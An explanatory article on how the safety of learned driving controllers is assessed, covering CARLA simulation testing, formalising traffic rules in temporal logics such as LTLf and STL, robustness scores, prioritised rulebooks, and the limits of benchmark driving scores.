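# Safety assurance of learned driving controllers: formal rules, simulation testing and proof

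## Learned driving controllers and the evidence offered for their safety

A learned driving controller is software that carries out some or all of the driving task and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Safety assurance means giving good reasons to believe that such a controller will drive acceptably on the road. In one common procedure, developers connect the controller to a driving simulator, record what the simulated vehicle does, and check the recordings against traffic rules written as logical formulas. If the recordings satisfy the formulas, the developers offer that as evidence of safety. The strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about the rules, the simulated drives and the simulator.

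### From hand-written planners to steering networks

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a chain of modules. In the classical arrangement that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, one module locates the vehicle, a perception module detects nearby objects and estimates their speeds, a planning module generates a trajectory, and a control layer turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

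Training can replace one link of this chain or nearly all of it. A learned planner may sit inside an otherwise modular system. ChauffeurNet (2019), for example, takes a picture of the scene drawn by other software and returns a trajectory. At the other extreme, a single neural network (a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps with numerical weights adjusted during training) maps camera images directly to a steering command. People call such systems "end-to-end", but Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term now covers much more. UniAD, an influential design from 2023, still has recognisable parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but it counts as end-to-end because its designers organised all of them around the final plan.

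*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) is the usual reference point for the simplest kind of learned driving controller. It describes a network that steers from camera images and has about 250,000 adjustable parameters. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's steering output and a human driver's steering, which the team corrected for any shift or rotation they had applied to the image. The training data did not mark the outline of the road. The NVIDIA team wanted to avoid recognising lane markings, guard rails and other cars one by one and then writing "if, then, else" rules about them.

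*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a hand-written planner built as a state machine with five states: road-following, left turn, right turn, straight on through an intersection, and hazard-stop. An engineer can find out when the planner will stop for a hazard by reading the conditions for entering the hazard-stop state. The program for a steering network contains no such conditions. It defines the network's layers, which can be the same in a network that holds its lane and one that drives off the road. The two networks differ only in their weights, and a weight does not correspond to a rule. Bojarski and colleagues had intended the last layers of their network to act as the steering controller and the earlier ones to pick out features of the road, but they noted that end-to-end training left no clear division between the two.

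The difficulty remains in more elaborate designs. Guan and colleagues observe that when a jointly trained system fails, the responsible component can be harder to find than in a modular one. The system may also have learned a shortcut, such as relying on the vehicle's own speed and route while making little use of the camera.

A car with a readable planner can still depend on parts that are not readable. The planner built by Dosovitskiy and colleagues changed state partly on the output of a learned perception network. Trained networks can still be analysed mathematically, even though people cannot read them. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) computed guarantees about steering networks from their weights, though for networks that they had deliberately kept small. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, had thought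 it very difficult, if not impossible, to verify that the large networks used for perception ensure safe behaviour in real life.

### What a test consists of

The ego vehicle is the vehicle that the controller under test drives. In the experiments by Ghalan and colleagues, it is a simulated Tesla Model 3 with one front camera, moving at a constant 20 miles per hour. The network controls only the steering.

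A test is closed-loop when the controller's actions change what it observes next. An open-loop test instead replays a recorded drive and measures how closely the controller's outputs match what the human driver did. Open-loop tests are easy to repeat and to run at scale, but as Guan and colleagues explain, they cannot measure recovery from the controller's own mistakes. After a small steering error, the next camera image comes from a slightly wrong position, which may be rare in the training data, and the next error may be larger. Bojarski and colleagues already had a simulator that could expose this drift. It passed a frame of recorded video to the network, applied the resulting steering to a model of the vehicle's motion, and warped the next frame to approximate the view from the new position. The other cars in the video still moved as recorded and could not react to the simulated vehicle.

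CARLA (Car Learning to Act), the open-source simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced, removes that limit by generating the whole scene. It runs on a game engine, with a server that computes the physics and images. A client program containing the controller receives sensor readings and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. The first release had two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of drivable road, 18 combinations of weather and light, and cars and pedestrians that followed simple scripted routines. It has grown a good deal since. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, list lidar, radar and satellite positioning among its sensors, and describe how it builds roads, traffic lights and lane markings from standard map files. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*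 (2026), which used six of its town maps, calls it a standard platform for developing and comparing driving algorithms. Its most useful feature for rule checking may be that it gives the tester the exact position of every moving object, the state of the traffic lights, the local speed limit, and the share of the ego vehicle's footprint that lies on a pavement or in a wrong-way lane.

Developers design a driving controller for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry that takes its definition from the engineering body SAE, mentions environment, geography, time of day, and traffic and road characteristics. The effect of one condition can depend on another. Ghalan and colleagues trained one steering network on a simulated highway and another on a simulated urban arterial road, both in clear weather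 only, and then tested each on its own road in fog. The highway network stayed in its lane, but the arterial network left its lane on every lap, so a claim that such a controller can handle fog is incomplete unless it specifies the type of road.

Within an ODD, testers work with scenarios, which are descriptions of traffic situations. An abstract scenario leaves some quantities open, while a concrete one fixes all of them. Fremont and colleagues designed a programming language, Scenic, for describing scenarios. In one of their examples, a pedestrian starts to cross in front of the ego vehicle after a delay of 7 to 15 seconds and hesitates on the way for 1 to 3 seconds. Setting the delay to 9 seconds and the hesitation to 2 seconds, and fixing the other open values, gives a concrete scenario that a simulator can run.

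Test results then go into a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on a draft United Nations regulation, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. Simulation is officially part of the evidence. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

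### Requirements and ways of checking them

A formal specification states what the vehicle must do, precisely enough that a recorded drive either satisfies it or violates it. Simulation and proof are ways of finding out whether the vehicle meets that specification. A developer therefore does not have to choose between formal methods and simulation.

The study by Ghalan and colleagues shows one requirement serving both. No part of the car may leave the lane. The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so the centre of the car may stray from the centre of the lane by at most

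(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres.

The researchers drove laps in CARLA and checked whether the car stayed within that 0.668-metre budget. They also used a simple model of how a car turns to convert the budget into a limit on sustained steering error, then calculated from the network's weights whether fog, darkness or low sun could push the error past that limit. Like any proof, this calculation needed an exact limit, whereas simulation tests can, and often must, be run without one.

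Simulation with an informal score is the oldest practice and still a common one. In the first CARLA experiments, in 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted a drive as successful if the vehicle reached its destination within a time budget, and allowed the controllers to ignore speed limits and traffic lights. Bojarski and colleagues recorded a simulated human intervention whenever the car strayed more than one metre from the centre of its lane, allotted six seconds to each, and reported the remaining share of the time as "autonomy", so that ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90%. The success rates, collision rates and driving scores that Delavari and colleagues found across about 100 papers are also informal scores. Such scores are good for ranking controllers but are much weaker evidence that a controller follows rules, because a vehicle in the CARLA experiments could run a red light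 and still be counted as successful.

Simulation with formal rules keeps the simulated drives but replaces the score with formulas. The tester writes one for each requirement, usually in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold "always", "eventually" or "until" something else happens. A program then checks every recorded drive against the formulas. Fremont and colleagues used their VerifAI toolkit to test an actual driving software stack this way in the hesitating pedestrian scenario. They ran more than 1,000 simulated tests and found several dozen violations of the safety formulas. Each violation is a definite result that an engineer can replay. Tests without a violation are harder to interpret, and they cause most of the difficulty in this subject.

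A proof about the controller starts with a declared set of inputs. Ghalan and colleagues took a clear image and a foggy image from the same point on the road and defined the set as every blend of the two. They used bound propagation, which works through the network layer by layer, to calculate a range guaranteed to contain the output for every input in the set. If that range lies inside the limit, the result holds for every blend, including those that no one encountered while driving. The result does not cover inputs outside the declared set, and the researchers say that such evidence can form one part of a safety case but cannot replace it.

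A runtime monitor can also check rules while the vehicle drives. Fremont and colleagues describe a monitor that determines whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD and, when the vehicle is about to leave it, triggers a fallback, such as a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a low-risk state or a call to a human supervisor. The monitor is meant to catch problems in time, so it needs accurate sensing, few false alarms and a fallback that is itself safe. It does not predict how often the learned controller will go wrong.

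A single project may well use all four combinations, and the lane-keeping study used two on the same networks.

### The argument from passed tests

If a developer has tested a learned controller in CARLA against formal rules and every drive passed, concluding that the controller is "safe enough" still requires several premises, each of which raises a separate question.

1. *The controller satisfied the rules in the simulated drives.* What does the checking program compute when it marks a drive as a pass, would the same drive pass again, and how hard did anyone search for a drive that fails?
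2. *The rules capture safe driving.* Which duties of a driver did someone manage to turn into formulas, with what numbers in them, and what did the formulas leave out?
3. *The drives triggered the rules and covered the ODD.* A rule about giving way to pedestrians has a precondition, namely that a pedestrian is there. Did the precondition occur in the drives, or did the rule pass because nothing ever called on it? And of all the situations that the ODD allows, what share did the scenarios reach?
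4. *Simulated results hold on real vehicles.* Would the real car, with its real camera and brakes, have done the same? Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways for the answer to be no: false confidence, when a simulator kinder than reality hides a failure, and false alarms, when a failure appears in simulation only.
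5. *Enough drives were run.* How low a failure rate can a finite number of passes support, and does it matter how the testers chose the drives?

*Therefore the controller is safe enough for its stated use.* Someone still has to say what "enough" means, and compared with what.

Most of the argument's premises hold to some degree and none is ever certain, so the argument is not deductive. Strong evidence for one premise also cannot make up for weak evidence for another. Ten thousand more drives on roads without a pedestrian crossing provide no evidence about how the controller behaves at crossings, and a perfect simulator does not make up for a missing rule.

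Road testing removes most of the worry about whether simulated results hold on real roads, but it exposes other road users to the failures that the tests are meant to find. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that road testing alone cannot establish acceptable safety, because a statistical comparison with human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. With a proof, the number of drives no longer matters for inputs in the declared set, but the choice of rule matters as much as before, and so does the choice of set. In the steering study, it also remains uncertain whether the results hold outside simulation, because the images that define the set came from CARLA.

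## Writing driving rules as formulas

Section 46.2-816 of the Virginia driving code forbids drivers to follow another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable", given the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the state of the road. A police officer can apply that wording as it stands, but a program that checks recorded drives needs a condition that is either true or false at each moment. Whoever writes that condition has to decide how close is too close, for how long, and behind which vehicle. *Scene Flow Specifications* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) shows that some plausible formulas for this rule report violations where there are none.

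### From a legal sentence to a formula

Woodlief and colleagues describe each instant of a drive with a scene graph. Each vehicle, lane and traffic light is a node, and labelled links record how the nodes relate, such as the ego vehicle being in lane 2 or too close to a van. A recorded drive becomes a sequence of these graphs, one for each time step. The researchers write their rules in LTLf, a temporal logic for finite sequences such as these.

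The simplest formula for the following rule is

always not (too close to any vehicle).

"Always", written G for "globally", means the condition holds at every step of the recording. Every case of unlawful following violates this formula. A car that pulls in ahead and briefly leaves a short gap also causes a violation, although few people would say the ego vehicle was following that car.

To express "follow", the formula needs some duration. "Next", written X, refers to the step after the current one, so

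always not (too close to any vehicle, and next too close to any vehicle)

allows one step of closeness and forbids two in a row. How long two steps last depends on the recording. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, a study of how to generate tests from formulas like these, ran CARLA at 20 steps per second. Neighbouring steps are then 0.05 seconds apart, which is far too short to count as following. A rule meant to cover two seconds would have to span about 40 steps.

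The formula with "next" has another fault. Suppose the ego vehicle is close behind a van, changes lane, and at the next step is close behind a different car. It was too close to some vehicle at both steps, so the formula reports a violation, but it followed neither of them. Woodlief and colleagues removed this error by giving the other vehicle a name, e, that refers to the same vehicle throughout the drive:

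for every vehicle e: always not (too close to e, and next too close to e).

The checking program runs a separate check for each vehicle. In the lane-change example, the van is "too close" only at the first step and the car only at the second, so no check reports a violation.

Woodlief and colleagues assume that the scene graph already contains a "too close" link, and leave its definition to whoever builds the graph. They suggest that the definition could use a range of distances, take account of speed or adjust for road conditions. A single fixed distance will rarely work, because a ten-metre gap that is generous in a slow queue is dangerous on a motorway.

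There is some evidence that people and thresholds agree on clear cases. *DriveDNA* (2026) is a dataset of ordinary driving with automatic labels such as "close following". An auditor watched 30 one-minute recordings for each kind of label and accepted 28 of the 30 "close following" labels. For "large headway", meaning a long gap to the vehicle in front, the auditor accepted 21, rejected 4 and was unsure about 5. But the dataset's cut-offs came from percentiles of how people drove, so "close following" means unusually close, which may not be unreasonably close in the legal sense.

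Turning any description of traffic into a formula raises the same problem of vague words. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) borrows the named-vehicle device to search recordings for a car that "aggressively" cuts in and nearly causes a collision. In its formula, the other car first drives in the lane to the right, then partly enters the ego vehicle's path, and then is fully in that path at less than some threshold distance. The formula has no separate condition for "aggressively", so the threshold has to capture both that word and "nearly".

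### Rules about sequences of events

Two more operators cover most of what traffic rules need. "Eventually", written F for "future", means that a condition holds now or at some later step. "A until B", written U, means that B holds at some step and that A holds at every step before it. Saha and colleagues use both in a rule about overtaking a bicycle:

if (behind the bicycle, and at a safe distance, and eventually in front of the bicycle), then next (at a safe distance until in front of the bicycle).

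The part after "if" is the precondition, which picks out drives in which the ego vehicle starts behind a bicycle and later gets ahead of it. The part after "then" requires a safe distance for the whole manoeuvre. Checking "eventually" requires no prediction, because the program checks the drive after it has ended and can inspect the later steps. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) likewise divides traffic laws into a trigger condition and a requirement, and treats a law without a trigger as applying throughout the drive.

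The result can also depend on when the recording ends. A drive can fail "eventually reach the destination" because the tester stopped recording too early, and a drive that satisfies "always keep a safe distance" has done so only up to the last recorded step.

Changing a single operator can change which drives a rule applies to. In Virginia, when two vehicles approach an intersection at "approximately the same time", the vehicle on the left must give way to the one on the right. Saha and colleagues tested a rule of this kind whose precondition said that both vehicles were away from the intersection at one step and both were at it at the next. This required them to arrive within the same 0.05 seconds, and none of the simulated drives met the condition. When they replaced "next" with "eventually", some drives qualified, with as little as 0.15 seconds between the two steps. But the new version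 also applies when one car reaches the intersection and waits half a minute for the other, which is too long to count as "approximately the same time". A faithful formula would need a time limit, and the statute does not specify one.

### Measuring how far a drive is from breaking a rule

Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on real-valued signals such as distance and speed. Its operators can carry time intervals, so a developer can write "always during the next two seconds" without counting steps. Checking a drive against an LTLf formula gives only a yes or a no, but STL also gives the drive a robustness score, which is positive if the drive satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

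The calculation starts from a predicate, a condition of the form f ≥ 0. For a gap that must stay at or above 10 metres, f is the gap minus 10. The definitions that Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, give for the rest of the logic build on that number:

- the score of "not A" is minus the score of A;
- the score of "A and B" is the smaller of the two scores, and the score of "A or B" is the larger;
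- the score of "always A" is the smallest score of A over the time interval, and the score of "eventually A" is the largest;
- for "A until B", take each step at which B might come true, find the smaller of B's score there and A's lowest score before it, and keep the best result.

Suppose a simulator samples the gap four times and records 14, 12, 9 and 11 metres. The predicate scores are 4, 2, −1 and 1 metres. The score of "always" is the smallest of these, −1 metre, so the drive violates the rule, and its smallest gap is one metre too short.

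Most traffic rules have the form "if A then B". *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of this, "not A, or B". The rule's score is therefore B's score or the negative of A's score, whichever is larger. Suppose the 10-metre rule applies only when the ego vehicle is travelling at 5 metres per second or more, and the vehicle's speeds at the four samples were 9, 8, 4.5 and 7 metres per second.

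| Sample | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Score of A (speed − 5) | Score of B (gap − 10) | Score of "if A then B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest number in the last column is 0.5, so the drive now passes with the same gaps as before. At the third sample the gap was still a metre too short, but the ego vehicle was moving slightly too slowly for the rule to apply. The 0.5 is a margin in speed, not half a metre of spare room. When a formula mixes quantities, an engineer cannot tell from the final score alone which one it measures. A vehicle that never reached 5 metres per second would also get a positive score, whatever its gaps.

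The standard score for "always" depends only on the worst moment. A vehicle whose gap drops to 9 metres once gets the same −1 as one that stays at 9 metres for a minute. Researchers have proposed many alternatives that average or add up violations, and Halder and colleagues introduce one that combines the size of a violation with its timing. None of these scores captures what happened between samples, when the gap may have been shorter than 9 metres. Each score also covers only one recorded drive, and a network that scores well on that drive may do badly on the next.

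Despite these limits, the number is useful because it distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass. An automated search for failures can therefore minimise it.

### When two rules cannot both be satisfied

Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo vehicle that encountered a scooter rider who had fallen into the road. The car swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. It could not both stay in its lane and avoid the rider, so a checker that treated all rules alike would have recorded a failure whatever the car did.

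One remedy is to write the exception into the rule, for example by permitting a vehicle to enter a bicycle lane to avoid a crash. Halder and colleagues consider listing every such combination in advance cumbersome and often intractable. According to a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, some early researchers used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which a driver can be justified in breaking a rule. More often, engineers give each violation a weight and add up the weights. But if a collision adds 100 points and each second over a lane line adds 1, then 101 seconds over the line count as worse than a collision. Engineers have to tune the weights to prevent such results, and weights that work in one scenario may fail in another.

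A rulebook ranks the rules instead. Its author states which rules take priority over others, and may give two rules equal rank or leave them unranked against each other. Halder and colleagues illustrate strict priorities with a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane. A trajectory that breaks the collision rule ranks last, however much progress it makes. Two others get past the obstacle but never return to the lane. The best trajectory leaves the lane, passes the obstacle and returns, which satisfies a rule of the form "eventually return to the lane".

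Chang and colleagues score a drive against a rulebook with a single number, the error value. Each rule has the weight 2^m, where m is the number of rules that rank below it, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the rules the drive violates. In their example, the collision rule has three rules below it, so its weight is 2³ = 8. The next rule has two below it and a weight of 4. The bottom two have no rules below them and a weight of 1 each. A drive that includes a collision and comes too close to something on the right, which violates one of the bottom rules, has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9.

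Powers of two ensure that a rule outweighs everything below it. If m rules rank below it in a strict order, their weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(m−1), and these add up to

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1,

which is one less than the weight of the rule above them. When some of the lower rules share a rank, their weights only get smaller. In the example, the three rules below the collision rule add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so a drive that violates all three still has a lower error value than a drive with a collision and nothing else wrong.

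The guarantee covers only rules that the author has ranked. If the rulebook doesn't rank two rules against each other, the one with more rules beneath it still gets the larger weight, even if nobody intended that. The error value also ignores severity, since a light touch and a high-speed crash both add 8.

Chang and colleagues measure severity by giving each rule a violation score. The score has the opposite sign to robustness, so a positive score means the drive broke the rule. For a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, the score is the kinetic energy the ego vehicle loses plus the energy the person gains. For leaving the drivable area, they start with the area of the car that lies outside it. That number stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so they add the square of the car's distance to the drivable area.

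Their benchmark has 19 objectives, taken from earlier research. These cover collisions, staying on the drivable area and on the correct side of the road, time to collision, clearance from people and vehicles, speed limits, lane position, progress and comfort. Some, such as lane centring, have no pass mark and only measure how far the vehicle strays. More than 10^35 priority relations are possible among 19 rules, so the researchers sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. A user can then change the ranking, for instance to put progress above road compliance for an ambulance on duty.

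### Whether an expressible rule is a correct one

Woodlief and colleagues reviewed all 207 sections of the Virginia code's chapter on traffic regulation. They set aside 93 that deal with administration or do not apply to a typical automated vehicle, such as a ban on driving for more than 13 hours in any 24. An earlier scene-graph language, which had no way to refer to the same vehicle over time, could fully express 87 of the remaining 114. It could not express five of the code's 12 right-of-way sections, because checking them requires a record of which vehicle arrived first or holds the right of way. SceneFlow, the language with named vehicles, can express 110 of the 114, or 96%. The other four are too vague to express in any logic. One prohibits reckless driving, which the code defines as driving in a way that endangers anyone's life, limb or property.

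The count of 110 includes the following-distance rule, for which the researchers wrote a formula without defining "too close". A rule is expressible if the language can state it once someone has supplied the basic conditions, but it is correctly formalised only if those conditions, including their thresholds and time limits, match what the rule was meant to require. The Virginia count is therefore strong evidence that the language is expressive enough, but almost no evidence that any particular formula is correct.

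The same division appears in work on other countries' laws. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses an STL-based language in which researchers have specified traffic laws of China and Singapore. One Chinese article requires a vehicle driving on a foggy day to have its fog lights and hazard lights on. The logic of that rule is simple, but someone must still choose the visibility at which a day counts as foggy. Manas and colleagues report formal versions of German and Vienna Convention rules for motorways and intersections, and add that encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that researchers often start with a subset. In one project they describe, McLachlan and colleagues rewrote the law in structured English, then in Boolean logic, and had legal experts validate the result. Dividing the work this way seems sensible, since an engineer can check the logic of a formula but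 has no special authority over what "reasonable" means.

Researchers can also check a set of formulas against people's judgements of actual trajectories. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) provides 92 scenarios, each with several feasible trajectories, along with human annotators' preferences between pairs of trajectories. For one pair, eight annotators preferred the first trajectory and two the second. From these preferences, Chang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the overall preference for each pair, then compared it with their rulebook's ranking. They left out progress and comfort because of limitations in the dataset.

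The new rulebook agreed with the overall human preference on 80.9% of pairs. Helou and colleagues had reached 82.3% with a random forest (a machine-learning method) trained on the preferences, and 78.4% with their own rulebook combined with a decision tree. The new rulebook's score is good for rules that people wrote in advance without using preference data. Adjusting the rules' thresholds to fit the data raised agreement to 81.8%.

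Individual annotators' median agreement with the overall preference was also only roughly 84%, and Chang and colleagues attribute much of the rulebook's shortfall to this variation. That is plausible, but a rulebook could exceed 84%, because one that captured the majority view exactly would match it on every pair, however many individuals dissented. The annotators were also comparing two trajectories, which may both be dangerous or both be fine, so high agreement does not show that a rule's threshold between pass and fail is correct.

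Chang and colleagues then changed the wording of single rules and repeated the comparison.

| Version of the rules | Agreement with people | Preferences that changed | Times a different rule decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.97% | – | – |
| Clearance: add up all shortfalls instead of taking the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Clearance: decide who is in front, left or right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
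| Correct side of the road: test only the car's centre instead of its whole outline | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

Overall agreement changed by at most about two percentage points, but the verdict changed for as many as 69 pairs and the reason for the verdict changed in as many as 251 cases. A developer who reported only the overall figure would hide most of these changes. The details matter because a safety claim usually rests on particular rules. A test report could describe passing either version as "stayed on the correct side of the road", but under the centre-only version, a car 2.164 metres wide, like the simulated Tesla in the lane-keeping study, could pass with about a metre of its body on the wrong side.

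### Whether safe driving is more than following rules

A vehicle can satisfy every formula and still drive badly, and a good driver sometimes breaks a rule. This is a serious objection to treating satisfied formulas as evidence of safety, and the work on formalisation includes several examples.

A list of formulas cannot replace the catch-all offence of reckless driving. A developer can write formulas only for the forms of recklessness they think of, such as high speed near pedestrians. Legislators include the catch-all because they do not expect to think of every form.

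Exceptions cause trouble even when the rule is clear. Woodlief and colleagues describe a Cruise automated vehicle that collided with a fire truck that was responding to an emergency. According to the company, the car identified the truck almost immediately but had difficulty predicting its path, because the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light. A scenario in which every other vehicle keeps to its own side of the road would not test this case, and a formula that describes only the ego vehicle would not cover it.

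People also care about who caused a problem. In one of the 92 scenarios, several pedestrians come close to the ego vehicle. The rulebook ranked evasive manoeuvres such as a lane change highest, because they gave the pedestrians the most room. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the pedestrians having created the short distance themselves. A clearance rule that measures only distance gives the same result whether the pedestrians or the car caused the short distance. A rule can include responsibility, as the formal model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does, but its writer must then define responsibility as precisely as distance.

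Formulas can express some forms of courtesy. One of the 19 objectives requires the ego vehicle to slow down enough when it is heading quickly towards a pedestrian or cyclist and will soon be near them. The researchers call this "acknowledgment", and it resembles how a considerate driver shows that they have noticed someone. None of the 19 objectives covers letting another driver merge from a side road.

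The best reply to the objection is that people can inspect an explicit rule and correct it. In the pedestrian case, Chang and colleagues traced the disagreement to the rulebook's ranking of extra clearance above predictable behaviour, and they reversed that order for the scenario. Choosing the order separately for each scenario raised agreement with people to about 86%, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the algorithm picked the orders that agreed best with the same preferences used to measure agreement. The correction was also crude, because it lowered the priority of clearance in that scenario no matter who had caused the problem. The researchers suggest that a rule which separates cases by who caused the problem would be better. Still, they could see what to change in the rulebook, whereas the random forest, which agreed with people slightly more often, has no single line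 that an engineer could rewrite after a disagreement like this one.

People can inspect a formula only if they can read it. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret STL formulas, and reply that in engineering practice experts write them or software derives them from data. If only the expert who wrote a formula can read it, the formula has less of an advantage over an informal score. A plain-language version beside each formula, stating its thresholds and time limits, would let a traffic lawyer or a regulator object to the 10 metres without reading the logic.

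Readers can also find omissions if they know what to look for. The 19 objectives include no rule about traffic lights, stop signs or right of way, so a vehicle could run a red light without breaking any of them, provided that it hit nothing and kept its distance. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their set is not exhaustive, and adding a red-light rule is straightforward. Inspection is much less effective against the hazards that catch-all offences are meant to cover, because a reviewer won't notice the absence of a rule that neither they nor the original author has thought of. A developer can revise the formulas to address a bad threshold, a known exception or a missing red-light rule, but has no comparable answer to the complaint that the list may be incomplete.

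## Running, scoring and searching simulated drives

A tester checks a controller against a formula by running it in simulated drives. The tester describes a traffic situation, a program fills in the values the description leaves open, and the simulator runs with the controller driving the ego vehicle. A program called a monitor then evaluates the formula on the driving data and computes the verdict.

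### One test from scenario to verdict

Chang and colleagues give an example in Scenic, the scenario language that Fremont and colleagues designed. The program picks a four-way intersection on the map and places the ego vehicle in a lane leading into it, with a route straight across. Another car follows its own lane at a target speed of 7 to 10 metres per second. The program also includes a simple script that drives the ego vehicle and brakes when anything comes within a set distance, between 10 and 20 metres. In a test, the controller replaces that script.

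A Scenic program describes how each road user moves, whereas OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language from the standards body ASAM, lets the tester describe only what should happen. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, use it to describe an overtaking manoeuvre. One car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, moves into the lane on the left, and ends up back in the original lane, 5 to 10 metres ahead. The description does not fix the steering or the moment of the lane change, so their tool, RoadLogic, has to find movements that fit. It uses a logic solver to find a sequence of manoeuvres and a motion planner to turn the sequence into trajectories. A monitor then rejects any simulation that does not match the description. The tester still needs a separate monitor to check whether the ego vehicle obeyed the traffic rules.

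Sampling then fixes the open values. In the Scenic example, a sample might be one intersection, one lane, and a speed of 8.2 metres per second for the other car. CARLA also has its own tool for staging scenarios, Scenario Runner, which stores the logic of a scenario as a tree (*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, 2022). The leaves are single behaviours, and the branching points run them in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives.

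The simulator then advances in short time steps. In *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros used CARLA's synchronous mode, in which the server waits for the client program before each step, and fixed the step at 0.05 seconds. By default, the server keeps the simulated world moving whether or not the client has finished its calculations, so a slow computer can make the controller react late. At every step the client sends the controller's commands, the server moves the vehicle, and the client stores the new positions and speeds, which form the trace that the monitor evaluates. Simulated time stops while the monitor works, so a slow calculation does not affect the drive.

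Their test vehicle had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. The controller was a conventional one with three hand-set gains, but the monitor would work in the same way on a network. The requirement was that the gap must always exceed a safe distance SD:

SD = v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes that the ego vehicle may accelerate at up to a = 5.4 m/s² during the response time and then brakes at b = 2.9 m/s² or more, while the car in front brakes at no more than B = 9.8 m/s². If both cars travel at 10 m/s and the response time is 0.05 seconds, the safe distance SD is 13.6 metres, so a gap of 12 metres has a robustness score of −1.6 metres. The researchers set the response time to one simulation step. A response time of one second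 would raise the safe distance to 48.5 metres, and many passing drives would fail.

With one set of gains, the cruise control violated the requirement for more than 300 steps, or over 15 seconds, while the cars waited at a traffic light. With another set, it violated the requirement only slightly at the same point and quickly corrected itself. Both would have failed a pass-or-fail test, but the score showed which gains were better. The team also required that the car in front go no more than 1.5 metres per second faster than the ego vehicle. The monitor reported violations whenever the car in front pulled away first from a stop sign or a green light. Zapridou and colleagues judged these violations harmless, which is reasonable, but someone had to look at the drives and interpret the verdicts.

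The verdict also depends on the instruction the vehicle was given. *Language2Drive* (2026) tests controllers that take instructions in ordinary language, and its CARLA monitor re-evaluates the trace during the drive. The tests come in pairs that share a scene. In one pair, the vehicle is told either to pass a slow truck safely or to stay behind it. A vehicle that stays behind the truck both times fails the first test and passes the second, even though the traces are identical.

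### What benchmark scores leave out

Researchers who compare learned controllers in CARLA usually report benchmark scores instead of verdicts on separate rules. The main one is the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route that the vehicle completed, R, by an infraction penalty, P. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the penalty as

P = 1 / (1 + sum of (coefficient × number of infractions)).

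The coefficient is 1.0 for a collision with a pedestrian, 0.7 for a collision with another vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A vehicle that completes the route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores 100 × 1/(1 + 1) = 50. A vehicle that completes the route but runs four stop signs also scores 50, as does one that drives without infractions but stops halfway, so the score alone cannot distinguish these cases.

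Until March 2025, each infraction multiplied the score by a factor of less than one under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*. The factor for running a red light was 0.7, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). The following table applies the penalties from before and after the change to an imaginary controller that runs one red light in every quarter of the route.

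| Share of route completed | Red lights run | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| 75% | 3 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| 100% | 4 | 24.0 | 38.5 |

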